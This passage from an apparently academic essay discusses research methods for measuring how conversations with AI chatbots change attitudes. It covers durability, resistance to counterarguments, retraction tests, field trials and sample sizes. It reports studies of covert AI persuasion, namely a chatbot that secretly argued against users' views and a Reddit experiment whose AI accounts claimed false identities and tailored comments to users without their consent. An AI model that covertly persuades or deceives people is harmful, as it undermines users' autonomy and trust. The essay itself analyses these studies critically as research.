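In the first row, the most attached residents may still change most, perhaps because people who enjoy conversation also listen well. Researchers could see that link in a survey and mistake it for an effect of attachment. In the third row, attached residents respond more to good reasons, perhaps because they pay closer attention. The extra 4 points depend on the quality of the argument. In the last row, attached residents accept the chatbot's view regardless of its reasons. The first and last rows look the same when the reasons are strong, so an experiment without weak reasons would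 miss the most worrying result.

Half of each group should get the text from an unfamiliar chatbot. If the warm group's advantage disappears with the unfamiliar chatbot, it depended on the relationship with the familiar one and not on a general change, such as a new belief that AI is conscious. An advantage that remains would be harder to interpret, because attachment may carry over to the new chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li et al., 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, their view of the generic chatbot had begun to resemble their view of their own companion.

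The main obstacle is that a month of talking to a warm AI produces little attachment. Suppose that going from no separation distress to the maximum would add 10 points to the effect of strong reasons and nothing to the effect of weak ones. The 6-point difference in separation distress in Kirk and colleagues' trial, on a 100-point scale, would then add only 0.6 points. If individual attitude changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 140,000 people across its four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. A null result from a smaller trial would be little evidence about people who are deeply attached.

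Researchers could instead recruit people who already have a companion they would miss, and randomly assign either the companion or an unfamiliar chatbot to deliver the weak or strong reasons. This would test attachment at its real strength and require far fewer people. But people may also trust a long-standing companion because it has given them good advice. To separate trust from attachment, researchers would have to measure trust beforehand and compare people who trust their companions equally but differ in how much they would miss them, and that comparison would no longer be randomized.

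Either experiment should include a decision that requires participants to give something up, because a good opinion of an adviser may not change what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But people who talked to an AI adviser donated no differently to charity than people who talked to a human or received no advice.

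## Reading the route from how the new attitude behaves later

Researchers often cannot control what a chatbot wrote, and first meet residents after they have come to support the driving charge. How the new attitude behaves later may still show how it formed. According to the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes that people form by thinking carefully last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more than attitudes they take from cues. Petty and Cacioppo's *Central and Peripheral Routes* gives the example of someone who accepts a proposal because it came up during a pleasant lunch. Once she forgets the lunch, nothing supports the attitude, whereas someone who compared the arguments with what she already knew has tied the attitude to many other beliefs.

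The psychologists Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty tested two of these predictions in *Personality and Persuasion* (1992). They compared people who enjoy thinking hard (those high in "need for cognition") with people who avoid it. In the first experiment, a television advertisement made both groups like a product about equally, but two days later the people who enjoy thinking had kept more of their new attitude. In the second, one message turned both groups against a food additive, and the people who enjoy thinking held on to that view better when another message defended the additive. Chaiken had also found support in 1980 for the idea that opinion change lasts longer when it comes from a message's content than from its source.

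Researchers cannot randomly assign need for cognition, so the people who had it may also have had better memories or more education. Even if careful thought does make attitudes last, other routes can produce lasting attitudes too, and persistence is useful evidence of argument-driven change only if they seldom do. If, for example, 80 per cent of argument-driven changes and 60 per cent of exposure-driven ones survive for a month, and both kinds are equally common, finding that a change has survived raises the probability that it was argument-driven only from 50 to 57 per cent.

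### How long it lasts

In the British experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

The effect of debunking lasted much longer in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the first experiment, talking with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by 16.8 points more than talking about something else. Two months later, belief had changed by an estimated 0.03 points since the end of the conversation (interval −2.2 to 2.3). Even if everyone who missed the follow-ups had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

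In 2026 *Science* published a warning about this article, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, but *Science* was still evaluating the corrected results when it published the notice. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, though these may not have included a two-month follow-up. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes another study in which fact-based conversations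 had a lasting effect.

Costello and colleagues take the durability as a sign that people seriously considered the arguments, as on Petty and Cacioppo's central route. But argument-driven change may also fade. Most of the attitude change in the British experiments disappeared within a month, even though the most persuasive prompt was the one that asked for facts and evidence. A likelier explanation than exposure-driven change is that people keep hearing about political issues from all sides, and new arguments can undo a change they had reasoned their way into.

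The conspiracy study also found a lasting change that direct evidence can't explain. Two months later, participants' belief in other conspiracy theories they had held was still 5.3 points lower than the control group's, although the conversations were about a different theory. Participants may have applied what they learned about weighing evidence to the other theories, or they may have picked up the AI's generally sceptical attitude, and either change could last.

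Measuring durability is harder than it looks. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the US presidential election and contacted voters again over a month later. The difference in candidate preference between the two randomly assigned groups was then 26 per cent of its original size, and no longer distinguishable from zero. Their main analysis therefore used each voter's own immediate change. If t0, t1 and t2 are a voter's ratings before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up, they estimated b in this equation:

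t2 − t0 = a + b(t1 − t0) + c × t0

The value of b is 1 if the whole change lasts and 0 if none of it does. The study's estimate of b was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44), or 0.25 assuming that the 16 per cent who didn't return had lost the whole effect. The study's mediation model gives a lasting effect of 0.82 points out of 100. Its mediator is the attitude just after the conversation, so the model can't show whether reasons, trust or repetition produced that attitude.

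Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is correlational but think confounding is unlikely, because only about eight minutes of conversation separated the first two ratings. Ordinary inconsistency in people's answers is a bigger problem. Suppose a voter's real preference is always 50, but she happens to answer 44 the first time and 50 the next two times. The equation treats this as a 6-point change that lasted completely. Adjusting for the first answer barely helps. If voters' real preferences have a standard deviation of 30 points, and both the random error in each answer and the persuasion itself have a standard deviation of 5, b will be about 0.33 even when all the persuasion has worn off. Lin and colleagues checked their method on simulated data, but the first two ratings in their simulations contained no random error. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is less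 precise, but random error doesn't bias it in this way.

In the Canadian and Polish experiments, some chatbots had to argue without facts or evidence. In Canada, this reduced the gain in people intending to vote for Pierre Poilievre from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points. A follow-up of participants who talked to each kind of chatbot would have told us more about the route by showing whether change produced with facts lasts longer, but the reported follow-up was of the American experiment.

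A thesis by Sheen, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), compared kinds of argument over time. A GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about legal kidney markets and free trade by appealing to overall welfare, moral duties, emotions or a story. Most of the changes lasted a week, but by seven weeks only the stories still had a detectable effect. When Sheen combined all the groups, some change was still detectable at eighteen weeks. The seven-week result doesn't show that the effect of stories lasted longer, because the differences between the groups may be due to chance. If it did last longer, that would be surprising if durability were a reliable sign of weighing arguments.

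Repetition can have lasting effects too. Hassan and Barber's participants still rated repeated statements as more true a week after seeing them. Haugtvedt, Schumann and colleagues (1994) compared several ways of varying repeated advertisements and found that the resulting attitudes were equally positive, lasting and confident, although they had quite different bases.

An attitude may also last because its cause is still present. In a typical experiment described by Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues, persuasion by a highly credible source fades with time. But residents who consult a trusted chatbot every day keep encountering the source cue. To learn whether their support for the charge would last without that cue, a researcher would have to ask a random half of them to stop using the chatbot for a month.

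The four-group design offers an easy way to check the assumption behind the durability test. Suppose bare assertion moves residents by 3 points and strong reasons move them by 10, and a month later the shifts are 1 and 7. The exposure-driven part has shrunk from 3 points to 1, while the argument-driven part, the difference between the two groups, has shrunk only from 7 to 6. None of the follow-ups described here varied the strength of the arguments, so they don't show whether conversations with AI produce this pattern.

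### Whether it withstands counterarguments

In a second experiment, Haugtvedt and colleagues presented counterarguments against the attitudes their advertisements had produced. Some attitudes resisted better than others, depending on how the advertisements had varied. So counterarguments can reveal a difference that measures of durability and confidence miss.

A month later, a second chatbot could argue against the driving charge. It should argue with residents who all support the charge equally strongly, since more extreme opinions have more room to weaken. Even then, firm resistance has several possible causes. Residents who are attached to the first chatbot may defend its view out of loyalty. Others may be confident because they think they studied the question carefully, even if they didn't. *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* (Lindenberger, 2025) distinguishes objective measures of elaboration,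 which capture how much people actually thought, from subjective ones.

Resistance is also an odd standard for reasonableness, because people who follow reasons should change their minds when they hear better ones. The second chatbot should therefore give weak counterarguments to a random half of the residents and strong ones to the rest. Residents who came to support the charge because of its merits might lose 1 point after weak counterarguments and 6 after strong ones, while loyal residents might lose 2 points either way. The gap between these losses is more informative than the average loss. Even a large gap wouldn't prove that arguments produced the original opinion, because someone who absorbed it through repetition may listen carefully to the first real argument against it.

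### Whether people act on it

Repetition can also strengthen the link between attitudes and behaviour. Berger (1989) found that people who saw an advertisement repeatedly recalled their attitude more easily, held it more confidently and acted on it more consistently than people who saw the advertisement once.

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give further reason to doubt that later behaviour shows whether argument or exposure changed an attitude. Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, but the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led to the most signatures. Each correlation below compares average effects across these versions.

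| Correlation across versions | First experiment (15 versions) | Second experiment (8 strategies) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude effect and signing effect | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Reported learning and attitude effect | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Reported learning and signing effect | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The prompt for facts about the issue fits this pattern. In the first experiment, it changed support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but raised signing by about the same amount as the others did (12 points, compared with 13). In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

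With so few versions, the two near-zero correlations are imprecise. If each version counts as one observation, the interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the interval around 0.18 from about −0.60 to 0.79. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, which left little variation for attitudes to explain. An experimenter therefore can't safely use one effect to predict the other, but the data don't show that the two are unrelated.

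Comparisons between versions of a conversation show even less about individuals. Suppose one version convinces 10 per cent of people, who all sign the petition as a result, and also gets another 10 per cent to sign who already agreed with it. A second version convinces 20 per cent, who all sign as a result, and has no effect on anyone else. The second version changes twice as many minds, yet both raise signing by 20 percentage points. Comparing the two would suggest that attitudes have nothing to do with signing, although everyone who changed their mind signed because of it.

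The same caution applies to the high correlations with learning. A version full of facts might make everyone feel better informed and also convince more people, even if the people who learned most were not the ones it convinced.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Existing supporters could sign without changing their attitude, so a signature is poor evidence that an attitude changed or of how it changed.

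The elaboration likelihood model makes the narrower prediction, which these experiments did not test, that people who have thought carefully act more consistently with whatever attitude they hold. A researcher could test this by giving residents who oppose the driving charge either strong reasons or daily repetition, waiting a month, and then asking them all to sign a petition for the charge. Among residents who by then supported the charge equally, those who had heard strong reasons should be more likely to sign. Because the two groups reached that level of support in different ways, they may also differ in other respects, such as how firmly they initially opposed the charge, so the researcher would need to match them on their earlier opinions.

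### Which reasons people can give

Someone who was convinced by reasons should be able to state them. Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) developed a measure of this ability in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*. A person's argument repertoire consists of the relevant reasons they can give for their own opinion and those they think others might have for the opposite one. A supporter of the driving charge, for example, might mention cleaner air and shorter bus journeys as reasons for it, and the cost to night-shift workers as a reason against it.

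The reasons people can give for the opposing view are particularly useful, because people have less motive to invent them. They also reflect the conversations people have had. *Does disagreement contribute to more deliberative opinion* (2002), a survey of 1,684 Americans, found that people who had encountered more disagreement could give more reasons, especially for views they rejected. But people can weigh everything a one-sided chatbot writes, be persuaded by it, and still be unable to describe the opposing case.

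A single measurement can't show what the chatbot contributed. *Argument repertoire* notes that high scorers tend to be older, more educated and more interested in politics, and that some may enjoy debate. So the researcher needs to measure each resident's repertoire before the conversation as well, or include a randomly assigned control group.

The harder problem is that people can find reasons after they have changed their minds. Suppose residents give an average of 2.0 reasons for the charge after a neutral chat, 2.8 after a chatbot supports it without giving reasons, and 3.5 after a chatbot gives strong reasons for it. The extra 0.8 reasons in the middle group can't have come from the chatbot. Residents may have been persuaded by reasons they thought of themselves, or they may have changed their minds first and then looked for a justification. Either way, more than half of the 1.5 extra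 reasons in the last group might have appeared without the chatbot's arguments.

Researchers can trace a reason to the conversation by writing six reasons of about equal strength and giving each resident three of them at random. If residents who heard about bus journeys mention buses more often than residents who didn't, the difference comes from the conversation. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected texts that researchers could search for such traces. Their 770 Italian participants discussed one topic with the same AI model every week for four weeks, and after each conversation wrote at least 50 words about what they currently thought. The last text came straight after the last conversation, so the texts can't show which reasons people would still give a month later. Every participant discussed one of the study's three topics with the AI, so the texts also can't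 show which reasons people would have given without it. Also, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four weeks.

When a resident gives a reason that can be traced to the chatbot, it shows that they remember what the chatbot told them, but that reason may not have changed their mind. People can also forget the argument that convinced them and keep the conclusion, so a resident who can't name a reason may still have had good ones at the time. In Sheen's thesis, a vivid memory of the conversation predicted attitude change, but an accurate memory of the argument did not.

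### What happens when a reason is withdrawn

A retraction test checks whether an attitude still depends on a particular reason. The researcher withdraws a fact that the chatbot used and sees whether the attitude returns towards its old level. In a hypothetical study, all residents hear five reasons for the charge. For half of them, one of the five is that a similar charge cut traffic by a fifth in another city. The other half hear an equally strong reason in its place. Two weeks later, everyone learns that the traffic count was wrong.

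| | Change in support before the correction | Change in support after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the traffic figure | +10 | +5 |
| Heard another reason instead | +10 | +9 |

The second group lost 1 point even though they had never relied on the figure, perhaps because the correction made charges in general look less effective. The first group lost 4 points more than that, and this extra loss depended on having heard the figure from the chatbot.

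That 4-point fall might still come from lost trust, because residents who learn that the chatbot gave them a false figure may discount everything else it wrote. To test this, the researcher could tell another group that the chatbot was wrong about something with no bearing on the merits, such as the number of roads that enter the zone. If their support also falls by 4 points, the correction lowered support by reducing trust in the chatbot. Support would also fall among residents who merely count reasons, because they would have four instead of five. The researcher could detect this by retracting a strong reason for some residents and a weak one for others, since people who only count reasons should respond equally to both.

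If support falls only when residents lose a strong and relevant reason, that is good evidence that their support depended on it. If support doesn't fall, that is weak evidence either way. People often go on relying on information after learning that it was false, a tendency known as continued influence (discussed by Chan and Jones, 2017, in *Countering False Beliefs*). Residents may also have found other reasons, so that support which began with the traffic figure no longer depends on it. Retraction is more informative soon after the conversation, before residents have had time to find them.

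Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that later corrections reversed the conspiracy beliefs an AI had produced. But most corrections do more than withdraw a fact, and one that supplies new counterevidence can change a belief whatever its origin. For a retraction test, the notice should therefore say only that the figure was wrong.

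The table shows what to expect of these signs under each route. Several entries, especially those for social proof and attachment, are inferences from how the routes work, because no experiment described here followed those attitudes over time.

| Sign | Reasons | Repetition | Social proof | Source cue | Attachment | How well it separates the routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attitude lasts | Often, unless new arguments undo it | Often, for at least a week | While the majority seems to hold | Tends to fade unless contact renews the cue | While the bond lasts | Poorly |
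| It withstands counterarguments | Weak ones more than strong ones | Sometimes | Until the majority seems to change | Until a more trusted source disagrees | Often, whatever their strength | Moderately, if their strength varies |
| People act on it | Sometimes | Sometimes | Most when others can see | When the source recommends it | When it pleases or protects the AI | Poorly |
| People can give reasons | The AI's own reasons, unless forgotten | Mostly reasons found afterwards | The number of supporters | The source's expertise | Mostly reasons found afterwards | Moderately, if the reasons are traceable |
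| It weakens when a key fact is withdrawn | Most when the fact was strong | Little | Little, unless the fact was the majority itself | After any error that damages trust | Little | Well if it weakens selectively, poorly if it doesn't weaken |

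## Measuring how much everyday AI use changes attitudes in a population

In the hypothetical city, residents who used a chatbot every day moved 10 points towards supporting the driving charge over six months. A newspaper campaign could have caused that shift, so the researcher has to establish the total effect of everyday AI use before dividing it among reasons, repetition and attachment. If the total is near zero, there is little net change to divide, though opposing effects, like those of the repeated microcredit claim, could still be cancelling each other out.

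Comparing daily users with occasional ones can't establish the total effect of AI use on attitudes. Daily users chose to use AI that often, and they may be younger or drive less than everyone else. Attitude change may also cause AI use, since a resident who is warming to the charge has more reason to ask a chatbot about it. Or a third factor may affect both AI use and opinion, such as an employer in the centre who starts giving staff an AI subscription and a bus pass. Recording everyone's opinion at the start helps only a little, because two groups that begin at the same level can already be moving in different directions.

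### Asking people to start or stop

Researchers can seldom make a random half of a city use AI, but they can encourage a random half to use it. In the 28-day trial by Shi and colleagues, participants got daily reminders to talk to ChatGPT. For the driving charge, a researcher could offer free subscriptions to a random half of residents. Suppose 50 per cent of those with the offer become daily users, compared with 30 per cent of the rest, and average support is 0.4 points higher in the group with the offer. If the offer changed attitudes only by changing use, the extra 20 per cent who became daily users must account for the whole difference, so daily use raised their support by an average of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 points.

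That assumption fails if the offer itself changes attitudes. If the city pays for the subscriptions, grateful residents may view its driving charge more favorably. As in other encouragement designs, the 2 points apply only to people who respond to the offer.

Time with a chatbot also replaces time spent on other things. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), the plan for a field experiment lasting several months, includes measures of whether participants watched their assigned creators, what they remembered, and how much less time they spent on other creators, television and offline activities. An AI trial needs similar measures, because if residents stop reading a newspaper that opposes the charge and chat with an AI instead, their support for the charge may rise even if the AI never mentions it.

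Researchers can also run the opposite experiment and pay people to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The study measured social life and well-being, not political attitudes, but it shows that researchers can enforce abstention for two weeks.

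Reading such a result as the effect of AI use assumes that stopping reverses what using did. An opinion formed over two years may easily outlast two weeks without the chatbot. Participants in the fourteen-day group also saw more people in person, and some described asking friends or colleagues what they would otherwise have asked an AI. If their support for the charge fell, this contact with other people might be the reason, rather than the loss of the AI. All the participants had agreed to stop for $40 a week, an offer the most dependent users might refuse.

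Both designs also assume that one person's AI use doesn't affect anyone else's attitude. But a resident convinced by a chatbot may convince a neighbour in the comparison group. Suppose AI use moves users by 4 points and their conversations move everyone else by 1. The comparison would show a difference of 3 points, although every resident had moved. Randomising whole neighbourhoods reduces this problem, since most of the neighbours people talk to would be in the same group, but residents still meet people from other neighbourhoods at work and online.

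### Launches, outages and bans

Companies often release a product in some places before others. A researcher can then compare the change in attitudes in places that have the product with the change in places that don't have it yet, assuming that attitudes in both would otherwise have changed in parallel. The assumption fails if the company launches first in places where opinion is already shifting, such as large cities with many young professionals.

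Timing is another difficulty, because the period with the cleanest comparison was also the one with the least AI use. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) uses a main window that ends six months after ChatGPT's launch, before it was widely used. Many more people used it by 2024 and 2025, but by then search engines had also begun to summarise answers and display Reddit threads more prominently, and both changes could affect how much people posted. The study also estimates that the share of machine-like posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more than in the control communities, so a researcher who infers public opinion from online posts may partly be measuring AI writing.

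Spillover is hardest to exclude when a product reaches everyone at once. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) estimates how ChatGPT's release changed the use of words that ChatGPT favours. It compares each word with a weighted combination of other words whose frequency had followed a similar pattern before the release. This works only if the release did not affect the comparison words. Because ChatGPT might shift all language, the researchers excluded close synonyms and kept only words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. A comparison that AI could not have affected would be harder to find for attitudes, because people who never use AI still read and hear what users think.

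Outages and bans let researchers study the loss of AI access without recruiting volunteers. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT to compare programmers there with programmers in other countries. As a check, it ran the same comparison for April 2022, when there was no ban. This method depends on the ban stopping people from using the product, but *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output in Italy fell only briefly because users found ways around the block. News of a ban could also change opinions about technology or government among people who had never used ChatGPT.

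An outage attracts less debate. It can interrupt work, but it usually ends within hours, far too soon to undo an attitude. Its timing is also not always random. If a service fails because millions of people turn to it during a major political event, the event may have changed their attitudes too.

### What usage logs add

Unlike these designs, usage logs show what people and chatbots wrote to each other. People can download their own histories and donate them to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 ChatGPT users this way and also surveyed them. With repeated surveys, a researcher could see whether a resident's support for the charge rose before or after the subject first came up in their chats.

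Knowing that a conversation came before a change in attitude rules out some explanations, but it doesn't prove that the conversation caused the change. A resident might get stuck in traffic, ask a chatbot about a congestion charge that evening, and support the charge by the weekend because of the traffic. To attribute the change to the conversation, researchers must assume that nothing else prompted both the question and the change of mind.

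Donors are also unusual. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their Character.AI conversations tended to have used chatbots for longer, to disclose more about themselves and to report lower well-being. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who donates, which can't fully account for traits that nobody measured. Public collections are even more selective. One source in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consists entirely of conversations for which users had created a public link, and people may well share the ones that went unusually well or badly. Logs also miss spillover unless the researcher surveys the users' friends. Logs are most useful inside a randomised experiment, where they can show how much contact with the topic each group had.

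### Eight weeks of covert arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring how much everyday AI use changes attitudes. The field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

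If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. Even with a good measure of earlier opinions, the 95 per cent interval around 0.034 would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.09. So the covert effect may be zero, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into persuasive conversations. That seems right for a chatbot that has to wait for an opening. It is less clear for residents who directly ask a chatbot whether the driving charge is a good idea, since they start the conversation themselves. The comparison group also used a chatbot for eight weeks, so any change that ordinary AI use produced in both groups would cancel out. The 0.034 therefore measures only the effect of adding covert arguments to everyday use.

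Three explanations for the gap seem plausible, and the first is that the topic rarely came up. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up 77 per cent of use. Any of these categories could include economic policy, but they also cover unrelated topics such as recipes and cover letters. If only 9 per cent of Kalla's participants raised the policy, and the covert arguments moved each of them as much as the open conversation did, the average effect across all participants would be about 0.03.

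The arguments may also have been weaker, because a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can slip a remark or two into an answer but can't make a full case. In the British experiments on political issues, prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive. Or users may not have noticed the remarks, since someone who wants help with a tax form will look for the number to enter and skip an aside about tax policy.

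Researchers could use logs to test the first explanation. The covert chatbot and the unmodified one should behave identically until the topic first comes up, so the same kinds of people should raise it in both groups. Researchers can therefore compare only those who raised it, without the bias that usually comes from selecting people by something that happened after random assignment. If the covert arguments moved these people by nearly 0.36, rarity explains the gap. If they moved them by 0.05, the arguments were weak or went unread. To find out which, researchers could ask new participants to read the same covert passages carefully. A large shift would suggest that the original participants were inattentive, and a small one would suggest that the arguments were weak.

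Fading probably explains only part of the difference. An open conversation has its full effect just afterwards, whereas some covert arguments would have been weeks old by the end. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on immigration in which 57 per cent of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. At that rate, an effect of 0.36 would shrink to about 0.20, still six times the covert effect.

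Eight weeks of data also can't show how attitudes change over years. If every further eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, attitudes would have shifted by 0.22 after one year and 0.66 after three. If half of the accumulated effect faded in each period, the shift would never exceed 0.07. Both assumptions fit the eight-week result. In laboratory studies of repetition, later repetitions add little, which favours the lower estimate. But trust in a chatbot may grow with use, and residents who change their minds may influence one another, which would make the shift larger.

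### How many people a trial needs

With two equal groups, the usual significance threshold of 5 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the researcher also measures attitudes beforehand, and those answers correlate with the final ones at r, the required sample size falls to (1 − r²) of the original, or 36 per cent when r = 0.8.

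| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group, no earlier measure | People per group, earlier measure with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 120 | 45 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.017 | 54,300 | 19,600 |

Halving the effect size d quadruples the number of people needed, because the sample-size formula divides by d squared. With about 1,050 people per group and a baseline correlation of 0.8, Kalla's study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.07, twice the observed effect.

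Remedies for other problems require even larger trials. Randomising neighbourhoods of 50 people to limit spillover would roughly double the number of people needed if just 2 per cent of the variation in attitudes lay between neighbourhoods. Encouragement increases the number far more. If an offer leads only 20 per cent of people to use AI, an effect of 0.034 among them becomes 0.0068 across the whole group. Detecting that takes 25 times as many people, or more than 120,000 per group even with the earlier measure.

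### Reach multiplied by effect

A conversation with AI can have a large effect in an experiment but a tiny one in a population, because most people never have the conversation. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The population effect is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect among them. Their chatbot and a three-minute video of a human advocate each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points among people who had agreed to take part. With the cost of getting people's attention included, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods were much easier to scale.

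The effect among people reached has since grown. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on the same policy and found that these raised support by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

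The reach of AI persuasion has not kept up with its measured effects. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that reported replies from 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted with AI text messages. If a chatbot moved all of those who replied by 20 points, it would win over about 3 in every 1,000 voters targeted. A video with an effect of 13.5 points would do better if it reached more than 2.5 per cent of them. Even the chatbot estimate may be too high, because it assumes that people who answer a campaign's texts are as persuadable as paid study participants, and they may already have firm views.

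Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because nobody assigned the spending at random and polls can be wrong for many reasons. A shift of 3 voters in 1,000 would be too small to detect when polls are off by four points.

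Unlike campaign texts, everyday assistants have many users, but only those who encounter arguments about the charge count as reached. Kalla's average of 0.034 standard deviations already includes participants who never raised the topic. If 40 per cent of a city used such a chatbot, the average shift across all residents would be about 0.014 standard deviations, plus any effect from what users passed on to others.

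### What participants have to agree to

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a covert trial on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. A covert trial on an open website might seem the most realistic way to measure these effects, but nobody had consented to this one. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments there between November 2024 and March 2025. Some were tailored to the gender, age, ethnicity or politics that a language model had inferred from a user's earlier posts. In 43 per cent of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own.

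The researchers told the moderators only after the study had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The preprint was withdrawn, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The experiment wronged the users and left no published estimate that others could rely on.

Full disclosure would protect participants but change what the trial measures, since warnings and disclosed instructions cut persuasion by about half in two of the experiments on source cues. As a compromise, researchers could ask people to join a long study in which a chatbot may behave in ways that will be explained only at the end, and let them withdraw their data after the explanation. Participants would know that something was being tested, but not that it concerned the driving charge. The study would still miss residents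 who refuse to take part because they distrust AI, and who may respond to it differently. Participants' consent also wouldn't cover the people they talk to at home, whose attitudes researchers would need to measure to estimate spillover.

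## Deciding which routes can be measured at population scale

A trial might show that everyday AI use raised a city's support for the driving charge by 1 point without showing which route was responsible. To separate the routes, an experiment has to control what a chatbot writes, and only the companies that run the chatbots can do that for a whole city. Other researchers have to use surveys, donated conversation histories and small experiments inside surveys. With these, they can find out how often people encounter arguments or repeated claims much more easily than how much attitude change this caused.

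### Arguments

Transcripts give some idea of how much argument ordinary AI use contains. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* classified what users wrote in 4.30 million public conversations from three collections and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. Among the political messages, 64.7 per cent asked for information or an explanation, and only 9.4 per cent gave an opinion or argued. In the largest collection, 8.2 per cent of political conversations contained an explicit opinion from the user. Researchers therefore have to survey people to learn their attitudes.

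The study did not classify the AI's replies, which may contain arguments the user did not ask for. Someone who asks how a congestion charge works, for example, may get five reasons for having one. To measure how much argument people receive, researchers would have to count the claims in the replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the British experiments on political issues, and record which side each claim favours.

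Even long histories contain little about any single policy. The 300 people who donated their histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* had an average of 461 conversations over about two years. If 3.9 per cent of those were political, the average person would have had about 18 political conversations across all subjects, and many people probably had none about driving charges. Typical users would have fewer, since the study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations.

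Researchers can also use surveys to ask people for their reasons. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) used answers from a German panel that represents the general population. Every year from 2014 to 2020, panel members were asked why they took part in surveys. Two researchers sorted 5,072 of the answers into 22 categories and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Researchers could ask in the same way why people support or oppose the driving charge and score the answers as an argument repertoire.

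Chatbots can help with such questions by asking follow-ups. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), this produced more detailed answers, though respondents enjoyed the survey slightly less. The chatbots also sorted the answers during the interview. Respondents tended to agree with whatever the chatbot suggested, so it sometimes recorded reasons they didn't hold. In a study of AI influence, a chatbot interviewer might supply the reasons it is supposed to record, so fixed follow-up questions would be safer.

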